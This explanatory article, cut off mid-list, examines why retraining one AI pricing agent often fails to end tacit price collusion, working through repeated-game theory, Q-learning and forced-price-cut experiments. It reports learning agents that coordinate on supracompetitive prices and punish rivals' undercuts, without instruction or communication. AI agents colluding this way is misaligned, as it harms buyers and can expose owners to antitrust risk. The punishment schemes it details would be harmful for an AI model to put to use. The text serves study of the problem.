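# Why retraining a single agent often fails to end a collusive or harmful convention among AI agents

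## What does it mean for AI agents to share a convention, and what does retraining one of them change?

Many firms let software set their prices, and some of that software learns from its own sales. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. When several sellers in one market use learning software, their programs can settle on prices above the competitive level, even though nobody programmed them to and they exchange no messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. There is some evidence of it outside the laboratory. In German petrol retailing, margins in two-station markets rose by 28% once both stations had adopted pricing software, while prices at stations without a local rival did not change. More generally, AI agents that learn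 alongside one another can settle into a pattern that no single owner chose and that harms outsiders or the agents' own owners.

Suppose two sellers, A and B, each use a pricing agent. Both agents have charged a high price for months, and seller A now wants its agent to stop, perhaps for legal reasons. The US Department of Justice holds that the Sherman Act, the main federal competition statute, applies in full to conduct carried out through new technology. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm alert, quotes a department official telling companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Bichler and colleagues point out that high prices are still legal in most jurisdictions when two programs reach them without any agreement or communication, but seller A may not want to risk a legal challenge.

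The obvious fix is to retrain A's agent and leave B's alone. Whether this lowers prices depends on what the retraining involves, whether B's agent is still learning, and what kind of pattern the two agents follow.

### The terms of the game

In a repeated game, the same players play a smaller game, called the stage game, over and over. In the pricing case, the stage game is a single round in which both sellers set their prices at the same time, customers buy, and each seller collects its profit. Repetition matters because each seller can respond in the next round to what its rival did in this one.

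A policy is an agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed, including the other agents' past actions. "Charge 1.78 if both sellers charged 1.78 last round, otherwise charge 1.51" is a policy. It also covers situations that never come up in ordinary play, and those parts start to matter once someone changes one of the agents.

The discount factor, δ, sets how much an agent values future profit. The agent multiplies profit one round ahead by δ, profit two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. With δ = 0.95, profit 14 rounds ahead counts about half as much as profit now, and a steady profit of 1 per round is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total.

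An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most, given the other agents' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing alone. The equilibrium of the stage game is a pair of prices, called one-shot Nash prices, at which neither seller could earn more in that single round by charging something else. Economists use these prices as the competitive benchmark and call any higher price supracompetitive. An equilibrium of the repeated game is a pair of policies, and there are usually many such pairs. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, including some well above the competitive ones.

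A price above the competitive level may be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game, or it may arise because two agents have each missed a more profitable policy. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reserves "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, because only such a scheme gives each seller a reason to keep its price up.

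### Conventions, collusive and harmful

A convention is a stable pattern of joint play in which each agent's policy fits the policies of the others. The same game may allow several conventions. This definition is looser than the best-known one in philosophy, David Lewis's from 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out. Lewis defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right, where everyone prefers to conform so long as the others do. The economist Robert Sugden and others object that some conventions solve no coordination problem. Sugden's example is two academics who swap houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but keeps it tidy because the other will retaliate after a bad year and forgive later. High prices resemble the house swap more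 than driving on the right, because each seller wants its rival to charge more, whatever it charges itself.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a shared convention for tasks in which two agents receive the same reward. Two policies belong to the same convention if, when paired, they earn at least as much as the weaker of the two earns with a copy of itself, less a small margin. Policies from different conventions fall short of that benchmark by a larger margin. Two conventions can yield equal rewards and still be incompatible, as English and French are for two people who each speak only one of them. The definition does not apply directly to competing sellers, because they do not share a reward. But compatibility is still a property of a pair, so inspecting one policy alone cannot establish it.

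Conventions also differ in whom they hurt. A collusive convention benefits the agents in it and harms outsiders, such as the buyers who pay the high price. A mutually harmful convention leaves its own members worse off than another pattern they could play. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines collusion as cooperation where people want competition, miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals.

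The stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, is a simple example of a harmful convention. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or catch a stag together, worth 2 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If both have learned to hunt hare, they gain from switching to stag only if they switch together.

An owner who retrains an agent to abandon a collusive convention gives up the profit from collusion, and so needs some other reason to retrain it. In a harmful convention, every owner would like to leave, provided the others leave too.

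### The market in the experiments

Calvano and colleagues built the simulated market that much of the later research has adopted. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes its demand model as the standard benchmark for the field, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) runs pricing agents, among them language models, in the same kind of market. Two sellers offer similar products, and the logit formula gives the share of customers who buy from seller i:

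qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the seller's price and aᵢ the quality of its product, set at 2 for both. The number μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the two products are; as it approaches zero, customers treat them as interchangeable. The last term, with a₀ = 0, stands for buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so a seller's profit per round is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

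With these numbers, the one-shot Nash price is about 1.473. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925. If both charge the Nash price, each serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 per round, and about 6% of customers buy nothing. If both charge the monopoly price, each serves 36% and earns 0.337, and 27% of customers buy nothing. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price therefore harms outsiders, because buyers pay about 31% more and another fifth of all customers buy nothing.

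The agents choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the previous round, so a policy can react only to the pair of prices from that round. This pair is the state of the market, and there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The discount factor is 0.95.

Researchers report the outcome on one of two scales:

- The profit gain is (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit). Calvano and colleagues use it.
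- The price index is (average price − Nash price) ÷ (monopoly price − Nash price). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use it under the name "collusion index".

Both scales run from 0 at the one-shot Nash outcome to 1 at monopoly, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Between those two points they diverge, because profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. The demand formula gives these values when both sellers charge the same price:

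| Price | Price index | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.699 | 0.50 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.775 | 0.67 | 0.322 | 0.87 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 0.337 | 1 |

The typical values in the two studies, a profit gain of 0.85 and a price index of 0.67, thus correspond to nearly the same prices. A very low profit gain may not indicate collusion, because the exact Nash price is not on the grid and two agents that both charge the nearest price above it have a profit gain of about 0.12.

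### How the agents learn

Most experiments in this market use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price, 3,375 cells in all. The cell Q(s, a) holds its current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing the best available price ever after. After each round the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

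new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest value in that state's row. The learning rate α controls how far one round can move the estimate. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.15 in their main experiment.

An agent that always chose the highest-valued price would never learn about the others, so it sometimes has to try them. In round t it picks a price at random with probability ε = e^(−βt) and otherwise takes the highest-valued one. With β = 0.000004, the value in the same experiment, about 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. Random exploration gives each cell about 20 visits in total. The researchers treat training as complete when the best price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. By then the agent rarely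 explores, so a price that looked poor in its few trials may never be tried again.

With enough exploration, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. That guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning. Suppose A's agent charges 1.78 in a state where the cell for that price stands at 6.00. If B's policy also charges 1.78 there, A earns 0.32, and with a best value of 6.30 in the next state, the update raises the cell to 6.05. If B's agent has instead learned to charge 1.51 in that state, A earns only 0.18, and with a best next-state value of 6.00, the cell falls to 5.98. The same action in the same state can therefore raise or lower A's estimate, depending on what B's agent has learned.

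This is called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best response to an opponent that always plays rock, but it stops being the best response as soon as the opponent learns, even though the rules of the game have not changed. Similarly, when B's agent updates its table, A's agent faces a different pricing market under the same rules. No general theorem guarantees that two Q-learning agents will converge, or that they will reach an equilibrium if they do, so researchers have to check both after training.

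### Three things called retraining

Seller A's owner could mean any of three things by retraining the agent.

- **Optimising again for the same reward.** The owner switches learning and exploration back on and leaves profit as the goal. Nothing in this procedure tells the agent to leave the convention. It will leave only if it finds something more profitable.
- **Training for a changed objective.** The owner rewrites the reward, for example by subtracting a penalty for prices above a ceiling. If the penalty is large enough the agent will stop charging the high price whatever B does. It is then a reformed agent, one that no longer follows the convention, and the open questions are how B's agent reacts and who bears the cost.
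- **Replacing the agent with a fresh one.** The owner deletes the old table and installs a new agent, either untrained or trained elsewhere with a different partner. The new policy has no fit with B's, even if its goal is the same as the old agent's.

Experiments also differ in whether B is frozen or keeps learning. If B is frozen, its table stays fixed, but its price still changes from round to round with the prices in the state. A can then treat B as part of its environment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use this to turn A's task into an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, for which a computer can find the exact best response. This calculation isn't possible if B keeps learning, because its reactions may change over time.

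| What A's owner does | B's policy is frozen | B's agent keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises again for profit | A's agent moves towards its best response to B's fixed reactions | Both policies shift, with no guarantee of where they settle |
| Changes the objective | B's agent goes on reacting to A's new prices by its old table | B's agent adapts to A's new prices |
| Installs a fresh agent | Two policies meet that do not fit each other, and only A's can adjust | The new pair may work out a convention of its own |

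It is debatable which column matches real markets. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider frozen policies the relevant case, because firms train pricing software offline before they deploy it. Calvano and colleagues also expect offline training, but they left learning on when they gave their trained agents new partners, to see how the agents would adapt. If the partner's firm updates its software every few weeks, the market falls somewhere between the two cases, because the partner is frozen only between updates.

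The simplest case to analyse is one in which A's agent is retrained to maximise profit while B's agent stays frozen. If B's reactions make the high price the most profitable choice for A, then the better the retraining works, the more reliably A's agent will return to the high price.

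## Why does an agent retrained for profit go back to the collusive price?

Suppose seller B freezes its policy and seller A retrains its agent on the same reward as before, A's profit. A's agent can learn from experience how B reacts to its prices, just as it learns how many customers a given price attracts.

### From a game to a single-agent problem

A single-agent decision problem, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the next state. The pricing market has all four when B is frozen, because once A picks its price, B's fixed policy determines both A's profit and the next state.

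Zhu and Lin (2025) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that this reduction works in general. If the other agents' policies depend only on the last K rounds, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem whose state is those K rounds. It then has a best response that is deterministic and also remembers only K rounds. If the other agents have memories of different lengths, K is the longest of them.

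So if B's policy depends only on the previous round, an agent that remembers a hundred rounds cannot earn more against it than the best agent that remembers one. Even if seller A installed a far more sophisticated agent, the most profitable price would be the same.

The reduction fails if B keeps learning. Zhu and Lin show that A's best response is also much harder to compute if B's policy is drawn at random from several candidates and A does not know which one it faces. The best response may then need more than any fixed length of memory.

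If the convention is a Nash equilibrium, A's old policy is by definition a best response to B's, so a retrained agent can match the old agent's profit but cannot beat it. If the high price is the only best choice at the current prices, the retrained agent will charge it too.

### What an undercut earns

Whether the high price is A's best choice depends on what B's policy does after A undercuts it. These are the profits per round in the simulated market described earlier, when B charges either the monopoly price of 1.925 or the one-shot Nash price of 1.473:

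| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The second row shows A's best undercut, a price of 1.66. A's share of customers rises from 36% to 62%, which more than makes up for the smaller margin. An even lower price would win more customers but earn less. If only one round mattered, A would undercut and earn 22% more.

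The simplest policy that removes this temptation is grim trigger, in which each seller charges the high price until one of them deviates, and both then charge the one-shot Nash price for the rest of the game. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) brought it into the theory of repeated games. The threat is credible because when one seller charges the Nash price, the other's best reply is to charge it too.

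Against this policy, A has two options. It can conform and earn 0.337 in every round, which is worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total. Or it can undercut, earn 0.412 once, and earn 0.223 in every later round. Conforming is at least as good if

0.337/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) ÷ (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

when the profits are not rounded first. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40%, far below their agents' discount factor of 0.95. At 0.95, conforming is worth 6.75, while undercutting is worth 0.412 + 19 × 0.223, or about 4.65. The undercut gains 0.074 once and then costs 0.115 in every round, so the first round of punishment already wipes out the gain.

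The threshold depends on which deviations the model allows. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same formula for a market with two sellers, but their sellers can choose only between the collusive price and the Nash price. With only that choice in the market above, undercutting to the Nash price earns 0.368 and the threshold drops to about 0.21. A seller with a discount factor of 0.3 is above that threshold but would still profit from undercutting to 1.66.

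### Why the punishment has to end

Grim trigger makes the high price A's best choice, but an agent retraining in a live market has to try other prices, and the first one it tries sets off the punishment. Suppose B uses a version of grim trigger with one round of memory. It charges 1.925 if both sellers charged 1.925 last round, and 1.473 otherwise. Once the punishment starts, A can't end it by going back to 1.925, because B's own price last round was 1.473, so B charges 1.473 again. A earns only 0.118 per round for as long as it keeps charging 1.925. Its best remaining choice is 1.473, and a competent learner will settle there.

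Retraining against grim trigger would therefore end the collusive convention if A's agent learned in the live market. The agent would return to the high price only if it trained in a simulation that could reset both prices to 1.925. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger among their trained agents. They give a similar reason, that one agent would eventually deviate during training and both would then be stuck with low prices until they happened to experiment together.

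A temporary punishment avoids this problem. Suppose B charges 1.925 if both sellers charged 1.925 last round or both charged 1.473, and charges 1.473 otherwise. After both sellers charge the Nash price of 1.473 for one round, B returns to the high price.

For A, only B's next price matters, so the 225 states reduce to two situations. With δ = 0.95, the values are as follows.

- When B is about to charge 1.925, A gets 0.337 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.75 by charging 1.925 too. The best undercut gets 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.64 = 6.72.
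- When B is about to charge 1.473, A gets 0.223 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.64 by charging 1.473. Any other price earns no more in that round and prolongs the punishment, so A gets at most 0.223 + 0.95 × 6.64 = 6.53.

A's best policy is to charge whatever B is about to charge, which is the policy of the old convention. A new agent with no record of that convention would learn the same policy if it explored enough. Both sellers are back at 1.925 by the second round, whatever prices the market starts from.

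However, an undercut costs A only about 0.5% of its total profit, because the punishment is short. In a market with noisy sales, an agent would need precise estimates to tell that undercutting earns less than keeping the collusive price.

### Harsher punishments

Economists call a short punishment followed by a return to high prices a stick-and-carrot scheme. The idea comes from Dilip Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), which is about how severe a credible punishment can be. In passages quoted in the blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), Abreu shows that the best two-phase punishment is harsher than permanently returning to the one-shot equilibrium. The first phase can be very costly to everyone, including the punishers, because the second phase rewards them for carrying it out.

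MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, reduces such a scheme to two conditions. No firm may gain by deviating from the high price, and no firm may gain by deviating from the punishment. Applied to the market above, they give these results:

| What follows an undercut from 1.925 | Lowest δ that deters it | Value of undercutting once, at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
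| Both charge 1.473 for good | 0.39 | 4.65 |
| Both charge 1.473 for one round | 0.65 | 6.72 |
| Both charge 1, the unit cost, for one round | 0.22 | 6.50 |

Conforming is worth 6.75 in every row. The last row illustrates Abreu's point that a single round at cost can deter sellers who are too impatient for grim trigger to work. This punishment also satisfies the second condition, because a seller that refused to price at cost would earn about 0.069 in that round but delay the return to 0.337 by another round. Calvano and colleagues' agents could not punish this harshly, because the lowest price open to them was 1.43.

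*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that every outcome players can sustain with credible threats can also be sustained with a single fixed punishment for each player, used after any deviation, large or small. If a player resists its punishment, the others restart it. The one-round rule in the second row works this way, since any wrong price during the punishment leads to another round.

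Trained agents behave more like this pattern than like grim trigger. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports one round of punishment and then a return in which the two agents match each other's price and move up step by step. Calvano and colleagues also compare their agents' behavior with Abreu's schemes, though the agents punished less harshly than they could have and returned more slowly.

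### Why retraining one agent does not select a better equilibrium

This market has other stable outcomes besides high prices. If both sellers charge 1.473 whatever happened before, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem describes how large the set of equilibria is.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the folk theorem in terms of the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the pricing market, B can hurt A most by charging 1.43, the lowest price on the grid, and A can still earn about 0.204 per round. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in an equilibrium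 of the repeated game.

In the classical proof, the players choose actions that produce the desired payoffs and keep playing them. If one player deviates, the others hold it to its minimax payoff forever. If the players value future payoffs enough, no one-time gain makes up for that loss.

This proof doesn't show whether the punishers would carry out the threat, which may hurt them too. Friedman's version avoids the problem by using the one-shot equilibrium as the punishment, but it covers only outcomes that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem for two players by having each hold down the other's payoff for a limited number of rounds after a deviation, before both return to the original actions. With three or more players, they need an additional condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers afterwards.

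With the discount factor of 0.95, the Nash price, the monopoly price and many prices in between can all be equilibrium outcomes. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes from the folk theorem that "the agents reached an equilibrium" conveys very little, because it rules out so few outcomes.

Retraining seller A's agent for profit therefore cannot move the market from one equilibrium to another, because at each equilibrium A's policy is already a best response to B's. Buyers would be much better off at the low-price equilibrium, but A's agent is not rewarded for that, and A cannot reach it without first giving up profit. Moving directly between the equilibria requires both sellers to change their policies.

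The theorem shows only that a high price can be stable even if each seller optimises perfectly and none has agreed to anything. It does not predict which equilibrium, if any, learning agents will reach.

### An agent that keeps its price low

Seller A can also change its agent's objective. Suppose the agent then charges the Nash price of 1.473 in every round, whatever B does.

If B plays grim trigger, the reformed agent A earns 0.368 in the first round, while B is still charging 1.925. B then lowers its price to 1.473 for good, and A earns 0.223 per round. Over 20 rounds, A earns 0.368 + 19 × 0.223, or about 4.60, compared with 6.75 under the old convention, so A's owner loses about a third of its profit. B's owner loses slightly more because B does badly in the first round.

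Buyers gain from the price war. The price falls by 23%, and more customers buy. The standard measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand rises by about 0.39 per customer per round, while the two sellers together lose about 0.23.

The reform has worked for the buyers, but it is costly to keep up. If A's owner goes back to rewarding profit alone, nothing in the training keeps the price low. To make the Nash price the agent's best choice against grim trigger from the start, the owner would have to subtract at least 0.11, about a third of the collusive profit, from the agent's reward in every round in which it charged more.

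The cost also depends on how B's policy punishes. Against the one-round rule from the second row of the table above, the reformed agent's price equals the punishment price. B's policy therefore treats every second round as a completed punishment and goes back up to 1.925, where A undercuts it again. A's total is then about 5.95, a loss of only 12%, while B's owner loses half its profit. Because B's policy is frozen, a change in A's price that buyers would barely notice can have a very different effect. If A had set its agent to charge 1.50 instead, the two prices would never match, B would stay at 1.473, and A's total would again be about 4.60.

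B's owner is unlikely to ignore such losses. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a threat is implausible if carrying it out also hurts the punisher, because the players could agree to drop it after a deviation. A frozen policy cannot renegotiate, but its owner can replace it. Replacing B's policy would not bring back the high price as long as A keeps its reformed agent, because B's most profitable reply to a constant price of 1.473 is also 1.473. The high price could return if A's owner used the replacement as a chance to abandon the reform.

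### What the argument assumes

The claim that retraining restores the high price depends on three premises: the convention is an equilibrium, B's policy responds to what A does, and the retrained agent optimises well.

If the convention is not an equilibrium, A has a more profitable policy available, and good retraining will find it. In the extreme case where B charges 1.925 whatever A does, A's best response is to charge 1.66 in every round, which is worth 8.23, or 22% more than conforming. Retraining then ends the convention, although A's price stops well above the Nash price and much of A's gain comes from taking B's customers. Studies disagree about how often trained agents reach an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found equilibrium play in about half of their sessions, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 1,023 of 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could gain by changing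 its policy.

Collusion is also an equilibrium only if both sellers are patient enough. In the model of Keppo and colleagues, one impatient seller makes the collusive price unsustainable. If A's owner trained its agent with a discount factor of 0.3, conforming to grim trigger would be worth 0.48 and undercutting 0.51, so the agent would undercut even though its reward was still profit.

The second premise fails if B cannot observe A's prices. In many online markets it can: Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers retrieve current and past prices with a simple query. Where observation is imperfect, Keppo and colleagues give a formula for the required patience. If B detects an undercut with probability ρ, grim trigger deters it when

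δ ≥ gain from undercutting ÷ (gain from undercutting + ρ × loss per round of punishment)

With the profits above, the threshold rises from 0.39 under perfect detection to 0.56 if B detects half of all undercuts. At a discount factor of 0.95, B needs to detect only about 3.4% of them, because a permanent punishment is so costly. The one-round punishment at the Nash price deters undercutting only if B detects at least 68% of undercuts.

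The formula assumes that punishment starts only after a deviation. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies cartels that police themselves in markets with uncertain demand, where a punishment can begin even though nobody has deviated. A longer punishment deters undercutting better but loses more profit when it starts by mistake. Under grim trigger, one such mistake would end the high prices for good.

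The third premise is that the retraining works properly. An agent that judges each price by its profit in the same round will undercut, because undercutting earns 0.412 in that round and the high price earns 0.337. An agent that looks further ahead but explores too little may never learn that B returns to the high price after a punishment, so it may settle on a low price. In both cases, A's owner earns less and buyers pay less than if the retraining had worked properly.

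## What happened when one pricing agent was forced to cut its price?

The best-response argument depends on the rival's policy making undercutting unprofitable. Researchers can check this in trained agents by overriding one agent's price for a round, letting both agents carry on with their learned policies, and recording the prices that follow. A forced-deviation test of this kind by Calvano and colleagues is the main evidence for the claim that pricing agents teach themselves to punish price cuts.

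### The test

They trained 1,000 pairs of agents in the simulated market described earlier. The pairs took more than 1.5 million rounds on average to converge, and their average profit gain was 0.85. In 28% of pairs, both agents settled on the same constant price. In another 37%, the agents settled on two different constant prices. The remaining pairs repeated a cycle of prices.

The researchers started from the prices a pair of agents had reached and forced one agent, the deviator, to undercut its rival for a single round by charging the price that would earn it the most in that round. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the deviator returned to its own in the next round.

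The most common shared price was 1.78. After a cut from there, the average prices, and the profits they imply under the demand formula, were as follows:

| Round | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | about 1.56 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| 3 onwards | rising | rising | rising |
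| After 5 to 7 rounds, usually | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

The deviator earned about 0.03 extra in the first round. In the second round, low prices left it earning about 0.07 less than before the cut, a loss more than twice the first round's gain. Over the whole episode, a cut from 1.78 lowered the deviator's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

That loss is several times the 0.5% calculated earlier for a one-round punishment, because the trained agents took longer to return to the high price.

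The researchers repeated the test for every possible price cut. The size of the cut made little difference to the rival's response. The rival lowered its price by 12% or 13% whether the deviator went from 1.78 to 1.74 or to 1.43. From almost every starting price, the rival's next price averaged between 1.5 and 1.6. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues put the share at 93.6% for the whole experiment.

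After a small cut, both agents dropped their prices far below the cut price. When the deviator moved from 1.78 to 1.74, for example, both charged about 1.55 in the next round. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and argue that it makes sense as part of a punishment, but would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance. They also note that the deviator, whose policy already fitted the coming price war, lowered its own price as soon as it regained control, even though the rival's last price had been high.

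Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the recovery differently, partly because pairs of randomly filled tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) repeated the experiment and found the same basic pattern. One round after a forced price cut, Q-learning agents of the same type responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that had been forced to cut lost money. However, Q-learning agents did not learn to punish in the study's trading game, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of market.

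### Longer cuts and other starting points

Calvano and colleagues also held one agent at the one-shot Nash price for five rounds before letting its policy set the price again. The average response had much the same shape as the response to a single cut, and prices recovered again.

Since each policy is a table with 225 states, the researchers could also start a pair from every combination of last-round prices and follow the two policies from there. A pattern of play's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which two fixed policies reach it. In 92% of sessions, all 225 starting points led back to the long-run prices. In 98%, at most three failed to. Across all 225,000 paths, the median return took five rounds, and few took more than ten.

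In one session mapped in detail, starting from any pair of prices other than the usual one led both agents to move towards the same low price and then climb. This happened even when both agents' prices had changed at once. The policies therefore reacted to any departure from the usual prices, regardless of which agent had deviated.

A temporary override by seller A's owner is therefore unlikely to work. If the owner fixes a low price for a week and then hands control back to the same agent, the high price will probably return within a few rounds, provided B's policy has not changed either.

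### Agents that cannot punish or do not look ahead

If punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when agents cannot punish or when they give no weight to the future. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases.

Agents with no memory cannot react to a price cut. Their average profit gain was 0.185, and they played the one-shot Nash equilibrium in 27% of sessions. Rounding to the price grid can account for about 0.12 of that gain, leaving only about 0.065 to explain.

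Impatient agents remember the last round but care less about later profit. The profit gain fell steadily as the researchers lowered the discount factor δ, reaching 0.16 at δ = 0.35. It then rose slightly as δ fell further, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a lower δ also gives new experience more weight in the updates, which can disrupt learning while agents are still exploring heavily.

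These checks answer an objection to earlier work. As Calvano and colleagues point out, Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning agents without memory restricted output even more than agents with memory. That looked more like a failure to learn than collusion.

Other variations give a less tidy picture. The online appendix reports the same measures for several changed versions of the market:

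| Version of the market | Profit gain | Rival's price cut in round 2 | Share of forced cuts that were unprofitable | Average length of punishment, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, main experiment | 0.85 | 13% | 94% | 5.7 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 | 8% | 88% | 11.7 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 | 8% | 90% | 18.4 |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 0.70 | 13% | 84% | 5.7 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | 1% | 43% | 9.6 |
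| Two sellers that remember two rounds | 0.57 | 3% | 44% | 24.0 |

With three or four sellers, each rival made a smaller cut but low prices lasted longer, and undercutting was still rarely profitable. Part of the fall in profit gain may come from poorer learning, because the table each agent has to learn grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three sellers' profit gain rose to 0.75.

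The punishment account fits the last two rows less well. Rivals barely responded to a cut, and undercutting was profitable in more than half of cases, yet the profit gain was still nearly 0.6. Calvano and colleagues attribute the weak punishments under random entry to the larger table and to uncertainty, which both make learning harder. That is plausible, but it means agents can keep prices high without an effective deterrent. An agent retrained for profit in those markets would often have a reason to undercut.

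### How close the agents were to equilibrium

A forced price cut tests only one deviation at a time. To check whether any other policy would have earned the agent more, Calvano and colleagues held the rival's final policy fixed, calculated the true value of every price in every state, and compared the best response with the policy the agent had learned.

In 50.5% of sessions, both agents were playing a best response at the prices they reached, so the pair was in a Nash equilibrium. The share was 67% among pairs with constant prices, 29% among pairs that alternated between two price combinations, and under 3% among pairs with longer cycles. The average profit gain was almost the same in the equilibrium sessions (0.854) as in all sessions (0.849), so high prices also occurred in pairs where neither agent had missed a better policy.

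On average, an agent lost only 0.2% of its discounted profit by not playing a best response. In many cases, it had just picked the grid price immediately above its ideal price when the one immediately below was better, or the reverse. Calvano and colleagues conclude that, once training is complete, there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", no matter how clever the opponent is.

The agents did less well in states that they seldom or never reached. A pair of policies is subgame perfect if each is a best response to the other from every state, including those that arise only after a deviation. The trained pairs were almost never subgame perfect, although the average loss across all states was below 2%. Some of their punishments were therefore not the most profitable reply available.

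The equilibrium check matters more to the retraining argument than the forced cut does. If A's agent already earns within 0.2% of the maximum against B's policy, retraining it for profit can increase its profit very little.

### Sellers that take turns

The agents in those experiments set their prices simultaneously. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) studied sellers that took turns, so each agent saw its rival's current price before choosing its own. The products were identical, the cheaper seller got the whole market, and costs were zero. In the main experiment, the agents chose from seven prices between 0 and 1, and the joint monopoly price was 0.5. Each agent based its choice only on its rival's current price.

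Of 1,000 pairs, 667 reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these settled on the monopoly price. Klein then forced one agent in each of those 241 pairs to undercut. Prices spiralled downwards, the deviator made a net loss, and the monopoly price returned after a few rounds.

The loss is unsurprising because Klein tested only pairs that were already in equilibrium, where by definition no deviation can be profitable. After the forced cut, the price in each pair stayed low for several rounds and then jumped straight back to the monopoly level. The average price across pairs rose gradually because the pairs jumped at different times.

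The outcome changed when Klein divided the same price range into 24 steps instead of six. Almost no pairs reached an equilibrium. Most fell into cycles in which the agents gradually undercut each other until one of them raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. The same agent raised its price each time, and it generally earned less because its rival undercut it.

Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level, so buyers were still paying too much. The higher-earning agent was playing a best response, but the lower-earning agent could have earned more by changing its policy. Retraining the lower-earning agent for profit would therefore probably have disturbed the cycle.

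### A forced rise and a permanently low price

In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) repeated the forced price cut in the market used by Calvano and colleagues and added three other interventions. They averaged the results over 80 training runs.

- **A cut for a limited time.** The partner lowered its price too, and both prices then rose gradually to their old level, as in the original test.
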